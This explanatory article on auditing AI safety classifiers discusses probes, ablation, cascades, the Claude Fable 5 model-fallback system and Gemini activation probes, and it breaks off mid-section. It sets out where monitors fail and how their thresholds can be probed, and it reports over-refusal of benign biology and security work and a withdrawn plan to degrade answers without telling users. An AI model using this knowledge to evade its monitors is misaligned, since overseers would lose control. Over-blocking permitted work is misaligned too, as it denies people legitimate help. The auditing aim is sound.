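# Auditing why AI systems flag, refuse or reroute requests, using interpretability tools

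## What a routing decision is and what an audit of one asks

A routing decision is an automated choice about whether an AI system answers an input, refuses it, hands it to another model or escalates it for review. Companies that offer large language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, receive far too many requests for people to judge each one, so software makes the choice. The software sometimes makes mistakes, such as refusing a nurse's question about a drug or letting through a request for help with a weapon. An audit of a routing decision is an attempt to find out why the system made it.

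Some tools for such audits come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a neural network while it processes an input. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as understanding the mechanisms behind a network's decisions well enough to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to use that knowledge in other practical ways. Public audits of commercial routers are rare, and most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and inspect.

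### Scores, thresholds and errors

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. The safety classifiers that guard language models usually compute a score that rises with the estimated chance that an input belongs to a restricted category, such as hacking, and flag the input if the score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier flags, and a false negative is a harmful one that it misses. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the opposite, so whoever sets the threshold has to decide how much of each error to accept. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, for instance, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set one classifier at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations.

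The input may contain much more than the user's question. Many systems now work as agents, in which a language model pursues a goal over many steps, calling tools to search the web, run code or edit files. The text those tools return becomes part of the model's input. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model, the company's checks cover search results, files and stored memory as well as the latest message. Content the user never typed can therefore trigger a block, and an auditor who looks only at the user's words may miss the cause.

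A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives from earlier layers, and the intermediate numbers this produces are called activations. A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and then computes a long list of activations for every token at every layer. Internal audit tools read or alter these lists.

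### Routing between models, between checks and inside one model

Engineers use the word "routing" for several different mechanisms, and an audit of one of them may reveal nothing about another.

Routing most often means choosing between models. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) surveys systems in which a router, separate from the models, matches each query to one model from a pool, usually to reduce cost. Under a simple rule in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), the router estimates the probability that a small model will answer correctly and sends the query to a larger model if that probability falls below a threshold. Safety systems use similar routing for fallbacks, in which a flagged request goes to a different and usually less capable model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported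 of Fable 5 at its launch. Moslem and Kelleher also distinguish routers that act before any model responds from routers that first examine a draft answer. An auditor needs to know which kind a system uses, because a router that examines drafts may react to something that isn't in the request.

In a cascade, the routing decision is whether to send a request on to the next stage. Moslem and Kelleher use the term for a chain of answering models, in which a query moves up to a larger model only if the smaller one's reply looks inadequate. Cunningham and colleagues describe a safety screening system in which the stages are classifiers. The first screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, which is more accurate but uses more compute. Because a flag at the first stage leads to a second look and not to a refusal, the system can tolerate many false positives there. In one version,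 about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage, and the first stage still accounted for roughly 77% of the system's compute. An audit needs to search differently for wrongful refusals and missed harms, because a wrongly refused request has set off both classifiers, while a harmful exchange that got through may never have reached the second.

Routing can also take place inside a single model, without a separate router. When a chatbot recognises a topic and refuses to discuss it, some computation links the recognition to the refusal. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) calls this computation "policy routing". Under the operational definition in Frank's companion paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), researchers may infer routing when an intervention changes the response but leaves detection of the concept intact. Frank reports that politically sensitive content was easy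 to detect in the activations of four models, with 93.8% to 99.0% accuracy. One of the four answered mostly with propaganda and another mostly with accurate information, so recognising the topic did not determine the response.

In a fourth use, which belongs to a different subject, "routing" is what a small learned layer does in a mixture-of-experts model when it assigns each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called "experts". Engineers designed this to save computation by not running every expert, not to apply a policy about which requests deserve an answer.

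### Three questions for an audit

"Why did the system flag this?" can mean at least three things: whether the decision was correct, what information was present in the model, and which information caused the decision. Each question needs a different kind of evidence.

An auditor can check whether a system's decisions are correct by comparing them with labelled examples, without examining the model's internals. The hard part is deciding how to label the examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of content that is very likely benign but that the company's classifier blocks out of caution. Blocking a harmless question inside that margin is a false positive, even though the classifier did roughly what its developers intended. An error count therefore means little until the auditor has said whether errors are judged by harm or by the developer's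 policy.

Researchers mostly use probes to find out what information a model's activations contain. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether the text concerns a weapon. If it succeeds on new examples, the property can be recovered from the activations. To check that this success doesn't come from the probe's own flexibility, researchers compare it with a second probe trained on random labels. Belinkov (2021) complained in *Probing Classifiers* that early work had largely assumed that a model uses the information a probe finds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it may not, because a layer may carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. They recommend probes for establishing that information is present and for suggesting hypotheses, but they reject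 causal claims that rest on a probe alone.

How well a probe recovers information from a component doesn't reliably show whether that component affects the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined a vision model that counts objects in images. At the middle layers, the activations for the objects influenced the model's count, although a probe could barely recover the count from them. At the final layer, a probe recovered the count accurately from those objects' activations, but they no longer had any causal influence on the output. This is only one model on one task, but it shows that a weak probe result does not rule out a component's influence on the output.

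Questions of cause require intervention. The simplest form is ablation, in which the researcher removes one internal component's contribution and observes what changes. A probe can supply the target. If a linear probe reads a direction *w* in the activations *h*, the researcher replaces *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

which deletes whatever *h* contained along *w*, and lets the rest of the network run as before. A changed output suggests that the network was using the deleted information. An unchanged output is harder to interpret, as Barez and colleagues point out, because the network may hold a second copy of the same information or reach the same answer by another path. The deletion itself may also be imperfect, leaving a residue or damaging a neighbouring concept.

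An interchange test, also called activation patching, replaces a component's activation with the one it has on a matched input. For example, the auditor might run two prompts that differ only in whether the writer owns the server under discussion, then copy one component's activation from the first run into the second. If copying from a harmless prompt into a flagged one weakens the flag, the component was necessary to some degree. If copying in the other direction produces a flag, the component was sufficient. Researchers seldom find a small set of components that fully passes both tests; Barez and colleagues say a small set typically explains 60% to 80% of a behaviour's variation. Explaining a refusal requires both locating the components behind it and identifying the concepts their activations represent. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025)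 reports on a competition that scored these two tasks in separate tracks.

A probe starts from a concept the researcher already has in mind, while a sparse autoencoder starts from the model's activations. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Each feature is a direction in the activations that appears to stand for one concept, and people try to label it from the texts that activate it. An attribution graph maps which features influenced other features and the output on a single input. Sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs both work on an approximation of the model, so they can miss part of the real computation.

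### A toy classifier

A small invented example shows how the three questions can receive different answers. Suppose a security classifier computes

score = 2*v* + 0.5*m* − 1.5

and flags any prompt with a score above 0. Here *v* is 1 if the prompt contains attack vocabulary ("exploit", "payload") and 0 if it does not, and *m* is 1 if the writer has malicious intent and 0 otherwise. Four kinds of prompt are possible.

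| Prompt | *v* | *m* | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, in attack vocabulary | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | Flagged, correctly |
| Harmless, in ordinary words | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | Passed, correctly |
| Defender's question, in attack vocabulary | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | False positive |
| Malicious, plainly worded | 0 | 1 | −1.0 | False negative |

Suppose the developers' test set contains only the first two rows, so that vocabulary and intent always occur together. The classifier scores 100%. Anyone could also predict *m* perfectly from the inputs, because *v* alone determines it. A report could truthfully state that the classifier is perfectly accurate on its test set and that the inputs contain full information about malicious intent. A reader would probably conclude that the classifier detects malicious intent.

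Interventions, however, show that the flag depends more on *v* than on *m*. Removing *m* from the malicious prompt lowers its score from 1.0 to 0.5, and the flag stays. Removing *v* instead lowers the score to −1.0, which cancels the flag. An interchange test supports the same conclusion. Copying *v* = 1 into the harmless prompt raises its score from −1.5 to 0.5 and produces a flag, while copying *m* = 1 raises it only to −1.0. The classifier relies on a shortcut, a surface cue that stands in for the property it was meant to detect. The shortcut does no harm until a distribution shift, a difference between test inputs and those in use, brings in defenders who write about exploits and attackers who avoid the jargon.

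If the operator raises the threshold from 0 to 0.75, accuracy on the test set remains 100% and the defender's question passes, but the plainly worded attack still gets through. Removing *m* from the malicious prompt now cancels the flag, because the resulting score of 0.5 is below the new threshold. The formula for the score hasn't changed. The cause of a flag depends on both the score and the threshold, so an auditor who has only the score can misidentify the cause.

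Real classifiers fail in much the same way. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open-weight models to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. The probes were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but they flagged 40% to 80% of a set of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Phrasing also caused errors. When the researchers kept the form of malicious requests but replaced the dangerous content with something innocent, such as changing a question about making a bomb to one about making bread, the probes classified only 8% to 37% of the results correctly. Paraphrasing the innocent versions brought accuracy back to between 83% and 100%. The probes also missed many malicious prompts from unfamiliar sources. Those trained on one collection caught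 only 0% to 31% of the malicious prompts in HarmBench, which was not in their training data.

These experiments show how much an auditor can learn about cause by changing the prompts carefully, without intervening on the activations. Their results also reflect how people had been training probes more than any fixed limit. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) found that detection improved consistently when the researchers appended an instruction to classify the input and then read the activations. The method is intended to stop an agent before it acts on a malicious input, but the researchers tested it only on single-turn prompts without tool calls.

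In a real model, the auditor doesn't have *v* and *m* as two clean numbers. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried something like the toy removal in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Google. They instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, took an existing probe for truth, and split the activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder of 16,384 features. They ranked the features twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in the feature. Two features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on how many features the researchers ablated. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe list flipped about 6%, and ablating random features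 flipped 1%.

When the researchers built the rankings on one half of the data and ran the ablations on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own, with random features still at 1%. The difference is modest and comes from one model on a task with one-word answers, and most answers stayed the same under every ablation. On this evidence, the features a probe weights most heavily are a better guide to what drives an output than random features are, but still not a good guide.

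## Claude Fable 5: requests handed to a weaker model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a system that hands some requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In April the company had restricted an earlier model of the same class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of software defenders because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Vetted partners can use Claude Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. Everyone else gets Fable 5, which is the same network with extra classifiers attached.

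### The path of a request

In its launch post, Anthropic named three areas in which flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one. The cybersecurity classifiers cover offensive work broadly, not only writing exploits. The company chose to divert most biology and chemistry requests because it no longer trusted the narrow bioweapons filter of its earlier models and preferred an overly broad filter to a later release.

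The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the technical report that accompanies the model, describes the cybersecurity check as a cascade modelled on Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. The first stage is a probe on Claude's activations, and the second is a separate language model trained as a classifier. The two outputs together determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

When a request to Fable 5 is flagged in the chat apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and a notice names the model. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic warns that switching back may set off the same flag, because the original request is still part of the conversation. Developers whose programs send requests to Fable 5 through the API get a refusal by default and must opt in to an automatic retry on Opus.

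According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. The company also wrote that it had deliberately tuned the safeguards to be cautious and that they were stricter than would be ideal. The 95% figure covers all users' sessions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with viruses or exploits. A toxicologist could have had a fallback in nearly every session without changing the figure much. The figure also doesn't show how many of the fallbacks involved harmless requests.

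Anthropic began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it would use the data to detect new attacks and reduce false positives, but not to train new Claude models. It also said it would log all human access to the data and, in almost all cases, delete the data when the 30 days ended.

### The safeguard that users would not have seen

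The launch version of the system card described a further safeguard, against "frontier LLM development" (work on building the most advanced language models). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the passage on his blog. Anthropic planned to make Fable 5's answers worse without telling users, rather than hand their requests to another model. It would do this by methods such as modifying the prompt, adding steering vectors (directions that push a model's activations towards some behaviour) or lightly retraining the model. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

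Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that critics worried academics could no longer benchmark the model or use it for research in the public interest. The secrecy angered them most. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called the plan "appalling". On 10 June, a day after the launch, Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had reversed the policy. Requests flagged in this area would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, like other flagged requests.

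In a statement that Willison (2026) also quoted, Anthropic's developer account explained the original plan. It said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be made robust, which takes time, while an invisible one can be narrower and produce very few false positives. The company called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Hiding the flag has some justification, because an attacker who sees it knows to reword the request and try again. But outside auditors depend on the same signal. Under the original plan, a user who got a poor answer about training infrastructure couldn't have told whether it came from the safeguard or from the model's ordinary limits.

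### Changes between July and September

Anthropic suspended access to both models in June and restored it after the US government lifted export controls on them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives the date the controls were lifted as 30 June. The models returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic acknowledged flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though these false positives later became less common.

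An August update to Anthropic's biology classifier cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate restricted from allowed content, then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Users should now see far fewer fallbacks on questions about symptoms, lab results or school biology, while virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the filter. The 85% figure covers all biology-related fallbacks, whether or not they were mistaken. Anthropic published no matching figure for harmful requests that the classifier misses, and said only that the new version still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

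Flagged biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, a newer model, while cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5 has its own classifiers for a narrow set of requests, so a request rerouted from Fable can still be blocked.

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. The cybersecurity filter now lets users look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more typical of attackers. To measure errors on defensive work, the company sampled security-related traffic from two older Opus models and used a language model to select the purely defensive sessions.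 Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 did, but more than Opus 5 did.

That result is only as reliable as the language model's labels. The improvements reported in the Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's August post on biology may also not be comparable. The card defines a false positive as a use the classifier is "not intended to block", which may leave out harmless requests inside the safety margin, while the post counted those requests as false positives.

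Anthropic's billing is another hint about where the false positives are. It charges for requests that its biology, distillation and LLM-development classifiers block before any output because, it says, those categories had the lowest false positive rates as of September. It doesn't charge for such blocks in cybersecurity.

### Complaints and benchmark scores

Security researchers complained immediately. In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), security veteran Matt Suiche said that asking for secure code, which he considers ordinary good engineering, was enough to get a user switched to a weaker model. "It seems to be keyword based," he said, and he thought any cybersecurity term would trigger the switch.

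Other reports are harder to reconcile. The writer at Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch and was downgraded, but got a normal answer to the same question when the article appeared. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, a digest of another outlet's story, lists bug reports of flagged benign messages and of a refusal to help edit a security architect's résumé. Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, relays one user's finding that the trigger can be the names of connected tool servers or the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message.

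Benchmark testers produced more systematic evidence, mostly as a by-product of their scoring. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects their results from before the June suspension. The testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering whatever Fable's classifiers blocked and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% by the first method and 55.56% by the second, dropping from second place to 94th. Since the two methods differ only on blocked questions, the classifiers must have blocked at least 37.6% of the test. The blocks look like false positives if judged by harm, since these are exam questions, but many were intended under Anthropic's launch policy on biology and chemistry.

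Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. An average over many kinds of work can hide a filter that makes the model nearly useless in one field, and so can Anthropic's figure of 95% of sessions.

Artificial Analysis, another testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and published a blended score. Evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long agent tasks. Some switches to Opus happened mid-task, and the software recorded them in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so an evaluator who didn't search the logs could credit Fable with Opus's work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because the 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

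### Is the filter looking for keywords?

App users learn that a request was flagged and which model answered. According to Anthropic's developer guide, developers using the API also get a category field that identifies the classifier responsible, though the API returns both classifier blocks and the model's own refusals as refusals. Neither group learns which words or file triggered the flag, what score the input received, or how close it was to the threshold.

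The cybersecurity filter consists of a probe on activations and a language model, not a list of words, so Suiche's guess is wrong if taken literally. But a trained classifier can behave much like a word list, as the probes that Wang and colleagues tested did when they flagged harmless questions about killing a Python process. It is still unclear whether security vocabulary raises the chance of a flag when the task stays the same.

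More anecdotes like these won't settle whether the filter responds to words or topics. A request for secure code uses a security word and is about security, so either kind of filter would catch it. People post about blocked requests but rarely about jargon-filled ones that went through. They may also have overlooked a file or search result that the classifier read. And Anthropic keeps changing the filter, so a complaint from June may describe an earlier version.

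One published result is weak evidence against a pure keyword trigger. Anthropic ran the Fable 5 safeguards on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to build working exploits for known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 episodes, but only after 27 turns on average. The task is offensive from the start, so a filter that reacted to vocabulary alone would probably have flagged it sooner. However, the average could reflect many early flags and a few very late ones, and a filter trained mainly on long agent tasks may treat a one-line question differently.

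An outsider could do better with a controlled test that varies wording and task separately. Four invented prompts show the idea.

| | Security vocabulary | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| Security task | "Harden this login form against injection attacks" | "Make this login form treat whatever people type as plain text" |
| Unrelated task | "Write a crossword clue for the word *exploit*" | "Write a crossword clue for the word *harvest*" |

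A keyword filter would flag the left column, and a topic filter would flag the top row. The tester would need many such sets, because rewording a prompt also changes its length and tone. To know the whole input, the tester should send each prompt through the API with the fallback switched off, in a new conversation without memory, files or tools. Repeating the prompts in random order over a few days would show whether identical inputs always get the same result and guard against a change of classifier partway through.

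The same set-up could check the report about tool servers by adding server names to a request that normally passes. Adding alarming terms one at a time would show how many it takes to push a request over the threshold. Requests could then be roughly ranked by their distance from the threshold, even though the score stays hidden. These tests cost money in biology, where Anthropic charges for early blocks to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on its safeguards, and an auditor sending hundreds of near-identical prompts looks a lot like an attacker to the company.

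Outside tests can show only the combined result of the probe and the language-model classifier. With internal access, an auditor could read each one's score and threshold and find which one caused a wrongful block. An interchange test between the two wordings of the login request could show whether the activations that carry the vocabulary also change the probe's score. The classifier's written rules and training examples would help the auditor tell whether Anthropic intended a block or the classifier learned a shortcut in training. The retained traffic would show how common each kind of error is in real use, if the auditor gets to it within 30 days.

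## Activation probes that screen requests to Claude and Gemini

The probe that screens cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 belongs to a family of monitors that AI companies like because they need very little extra computation. These monitors score activations that the language model already computes while processing a request, whereas a separate language model would have to process the whole conversation again.

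Two papers from January 2026 describe such probes in detail. Cunningham and colleagues built theirs for Constitutional Classifiers++, a system that guards Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, by Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google used the findings when it added probes to the public versions of Gemini. The same combination of a probe and a language-model classifier has since spread to the cybersecurity safeguards of Claude Opus 5, according to the security company NeuralTrust.

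### From token scores to one score for the text

A linear probe gives each token a score. If *h*ₜ is the list of activations at token *t*, the score is

*s*ₜ = *w*·*h*ₜ + *b*

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Training consists of finding values of *w* and *b* that give high scores to harmful examples and low scores to harmless ones. Researchers call this raw score a logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), converts it to a number between 0 and 1, so that a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of +2 becomes 0.88.

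The system needs one decision about the whole text, so its designers have to choose how to combine the token scores. The simplest way is to take the mean, and it fails badly on long inputs. Suppose a user pastes in 10,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code, and ten consecutive tokens ask for something harmful. Those ten score +2 and the other 9,990 score −1. The mean is

(10 × 2 − 9,990 × 1) / 10,000 = −0.997

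With a threshold of 0, the text passes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the same code without the harmful passage would score −1, and a threshold between −1 and −0.997 would flag many harmless texts.

If the system averages every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, the window that covers the harmful passage averages +2, so the system flags the text. It also identifies the passage, so a reviewer can read it without searching the other 9,990 tokens.

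An earlier Anthropic study dealt with the same problem in a slightly different way. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, used an exponential moving average, which blends each new score half and half with the running average so far:

*e*ₜ = 0.5*s*ₜ + 0.5*e*ₜ₋₁

The final score is the highest value the running average reaches. In the example, the running average of the raw scores climbs from −1 to just under +2 over the ten harmful tokens. It needs less memory than a window, since the system stores one number instead of the last ten scores, but it reacts more strongly to a stray token. A single token at +2 among others at −1 lifts the running average to 0.5, enough for a flag, while the ten-token window containing it averages −0.7.

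Taking a maximum creates a different problem on long texts, because every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold and windows were independent, a message of 100 tokens would set off a false alarm about 0.01% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens about 59% of the time. Real windows overlap, so the true figures would differ, but a threshold that works for chat messages can still be far too low for a large codebase.

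### Cascades with one threshold or two

A cascade with one threshold works as a filter, in which only texts that score above the threshold go on to the more expensive classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give its cost as

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* *C*₂

where *C*₁ and *C*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that goes on to the second. They ignore harmful traffic because it is such a small fraction of the total.

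The second classifier, which takes more compute, never checks harmful texts that the first one misses, but the first can also prevent errors. In some of the researchers' tests, the cascade was slightly more accurate than the second classifier alone, probably because the first had screened out harmless texts that the second would have flagged. The researchers warn that this gain may vanish if people learn to write requests that the first classifier misses.

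With two thresholds, the probe can also flag a text by itself. Suppose the thresholds are −2 and +3. The probe passes a text that scores −4, flags one that scores +5, and sends one that scores +1 to a language model, which decides. An auditor investigating a wrongful flag therefore has to find out whether the probe or the language model flagged the text. If the probe scored it +5, the language model never read it, and asking that model for its reasons would produce an explanation of a decision it didn't make.

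### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's previous system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for Claude's reply. The second classifier received only the reply, and some replies look harmful only when read with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, a language model that assesses the prompt, then repeatedly assesses the reply alongside the prompt as Claude writes it. Either the user's text or Claude's can therefore trigger a flag. The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair.

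To reduce computation, the team trained a linear probe to do the same job on Claude's activations. The probe reads every layer at once, and versions that read fewer layers did consistently worse. The team estimates that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

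Training the probe was awkward because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe has to score every token. Two conversations can open with the same paragraphs before one turns to nerve agents. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, even though it is harmless.

The researchers made two changes. They averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens, so that a single stray score couldn't condemn a text. They also gave more weight in training to the positions where the probe was most confident of harm. If *z*ₜ is the averaged logit at token *t*, the weight of that position is

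e^*z*ₜ / (sum of e^*z* over all positions)

For smoothed scores of −3, −3 and +2, the two low-scoring positions each get less than 1% of the weight and the high-scoring one gets nearly 99%. In a harmful exchange, the harmless opening therefore has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, almost the whole penalty falls on the position wrongly given a high score, which trains the probe to avoid false alarms. Smoothing the scores and weighting the positions each reduced the share of harmful exchanges that the probe missed, and using both worked best.

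Two details of this training matter for an audit. In use, the system replaces the 16-token window with an exponential moving average, so anyone who recomputes a score with the window will get a slightly different number. And the training labels for the probe they analysed were scores from another classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. That probe learned to imitate a second model's judgement of Anthropic's written rules. When it flags something wrongly, the error may be its own or one it copied, and scoring the same text with the other classifier would help to tell which. (Labels straight from the synthetic data gave similar performance, so the copying wasn't essential.)

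In the final system the probe monitors every exchange. When its score crosses a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. About 5.5% of traffic took this route. The system then combines the two logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier)

The probe's score therefore still affects the final decision after the probe has sent an exchange to the classifier. Suppose, with invented scores and a final threshold of 0, that the probe gives +4 and the classifier −3. The weighted total is 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, so the system refuses, although the classifier alone would have allowed the exchange. If the classifier gives −6 instead, the total is −0.5 and the system allows the exchange.

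Cunningham and colleagues combine the probe with a small external classifier because the two tend to make different mistakes. On a set of harmful exchanges, the probe's ranking matched the small classifier's less closely than two external classifiers' rankings matched each other. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the external classifiers did. A chemist whose question was wrongly refused would have good reason to ask how much the probe contributed to the score.

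The cascade formula explains almost all of the saving in compute. If one run of the second-stage classifier counts as 1 unit, the first classifier in the version without a probe used about a third of a unit, ran on everything and sent on 10% of traffic, for a total of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe uses almost no compute and sends on 5.5%, for a total of about 0.055. This matches the roughly eightfold saving the researchers report. The saving is more than 40-fold compared with the original exchange classifier, but some of that came from a newer and more efficient second-stage classifier, which alone cut the system's compute by a factor of about three.

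### What a flag rate of 0.05% means

Anthropic tested the final system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, so the system scored the traffic but didn't act on the results. It flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first Constitutional Classifiers in 2025.

The researchers also measured how often four of their own systems refused requests in production traffic. Their version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of requests, the exchange classifier 0.038%, the cascade without a probe 0.036% and the final system 0.050%. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but didn't lower the refusal rate below that of the cascade it replaced. The systems didn't all run on the same traffic, so the small differences may not mean much.

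Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the refusal rate "on harmless queries" as 0.05%. In the paper, 0.05% is the share of all queries, harmful or harmless, that the system refuses. The two rates are nearly equal if harmful queries are very rare, but neither measures how many of the flagged queries were harmful.

Suppose, for example, that the system handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. It flags 500 exchanges (0.05%), including 90 of the harmful ones.

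| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 410 | 999,490 | 999,900 |
| Total | 500 | 999,500 | 1,000,000 |

The system catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 0.041% of harmless ones. Harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so in a million exchanges the system makes 90 correct flags and 410 false ones, which means only 18% of its flags are correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct while it catches the same 90 exchanges, it could make only 10 false flags in a million exchanges.

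If only 10 of the million exchanges were harmful and the system caught 9, it could still flag 500, and 1.8% of those flags would be correct. The flag rate alone can't distinguish these cases. Reviewers can estimate the share of correct flags by reading a random sample of flagged exchanges. Misses are much harder to count, because in the table a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average. An auditor would do better to review exchanges that scored just below a threshold, or to submit test cases with known answers.

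### Gemini's probes and long inputs

Kramár and colleagues worked on cybersecurity, where harmful requests closely resemble everyday questions from defenders and programmers. Their probes read activations from one layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, only while the model processes the input.

The researchers deliberately tested the probes on kinds of data that were missing from training. No prompt appeared in more than one split. For ordinary requests, they used non-coding prompts for validation and coding prompts for testing. They split the main datasets as follows.

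| Data | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short ordinary requests | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Short harmless security questions | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harmless security conversations over several turns | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long harmless coding inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Short requests for cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conversations that turn into such requests | Yes | No | Yes |
| Long inputs containing such requests | No | No | Yes |

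The researchers made long harmless inputs, averaging more than 900,000 tokens, by surrounding coding questions with whole software repositories. For the long malicious inputs, they placed a harmful request at the start, at the end or before the last repository. They left long inputs out of training because the activations take up so much memory.

A probe that averages its scores failed almost completely on the long inputs, as one would expect, since averaging dilutes a few high scores among many low ones. The results below come from the team's main comparison.

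| Classifier | Short malicious requests missed | Long malicious inputs missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Short harmless security questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 11.41% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 10.07% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.31% | 0.4% | 7.76% | 4.70% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 6.04% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 6.71% |
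| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.7% | 14.09% |

An attention probe takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps on texts of moderate length, but the weights must still add up to 1. Suppose ten harmful tokens each get 148 times the weight of an ordinary token. They hold about 13% of the total weight in a text of 10,000 tokens, but less than 0.2% in a text of 900,000, where the ordinary tokens again dominate the average.

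MultiMax, the remedy that Kramár and colleagues propose, drops the average. A small neural network first transforms each token's activations into a shorter list *y*ⱼ. Several parallel scorers, called heads, then each pick out the token that scores highest, and the probe adds up their results:

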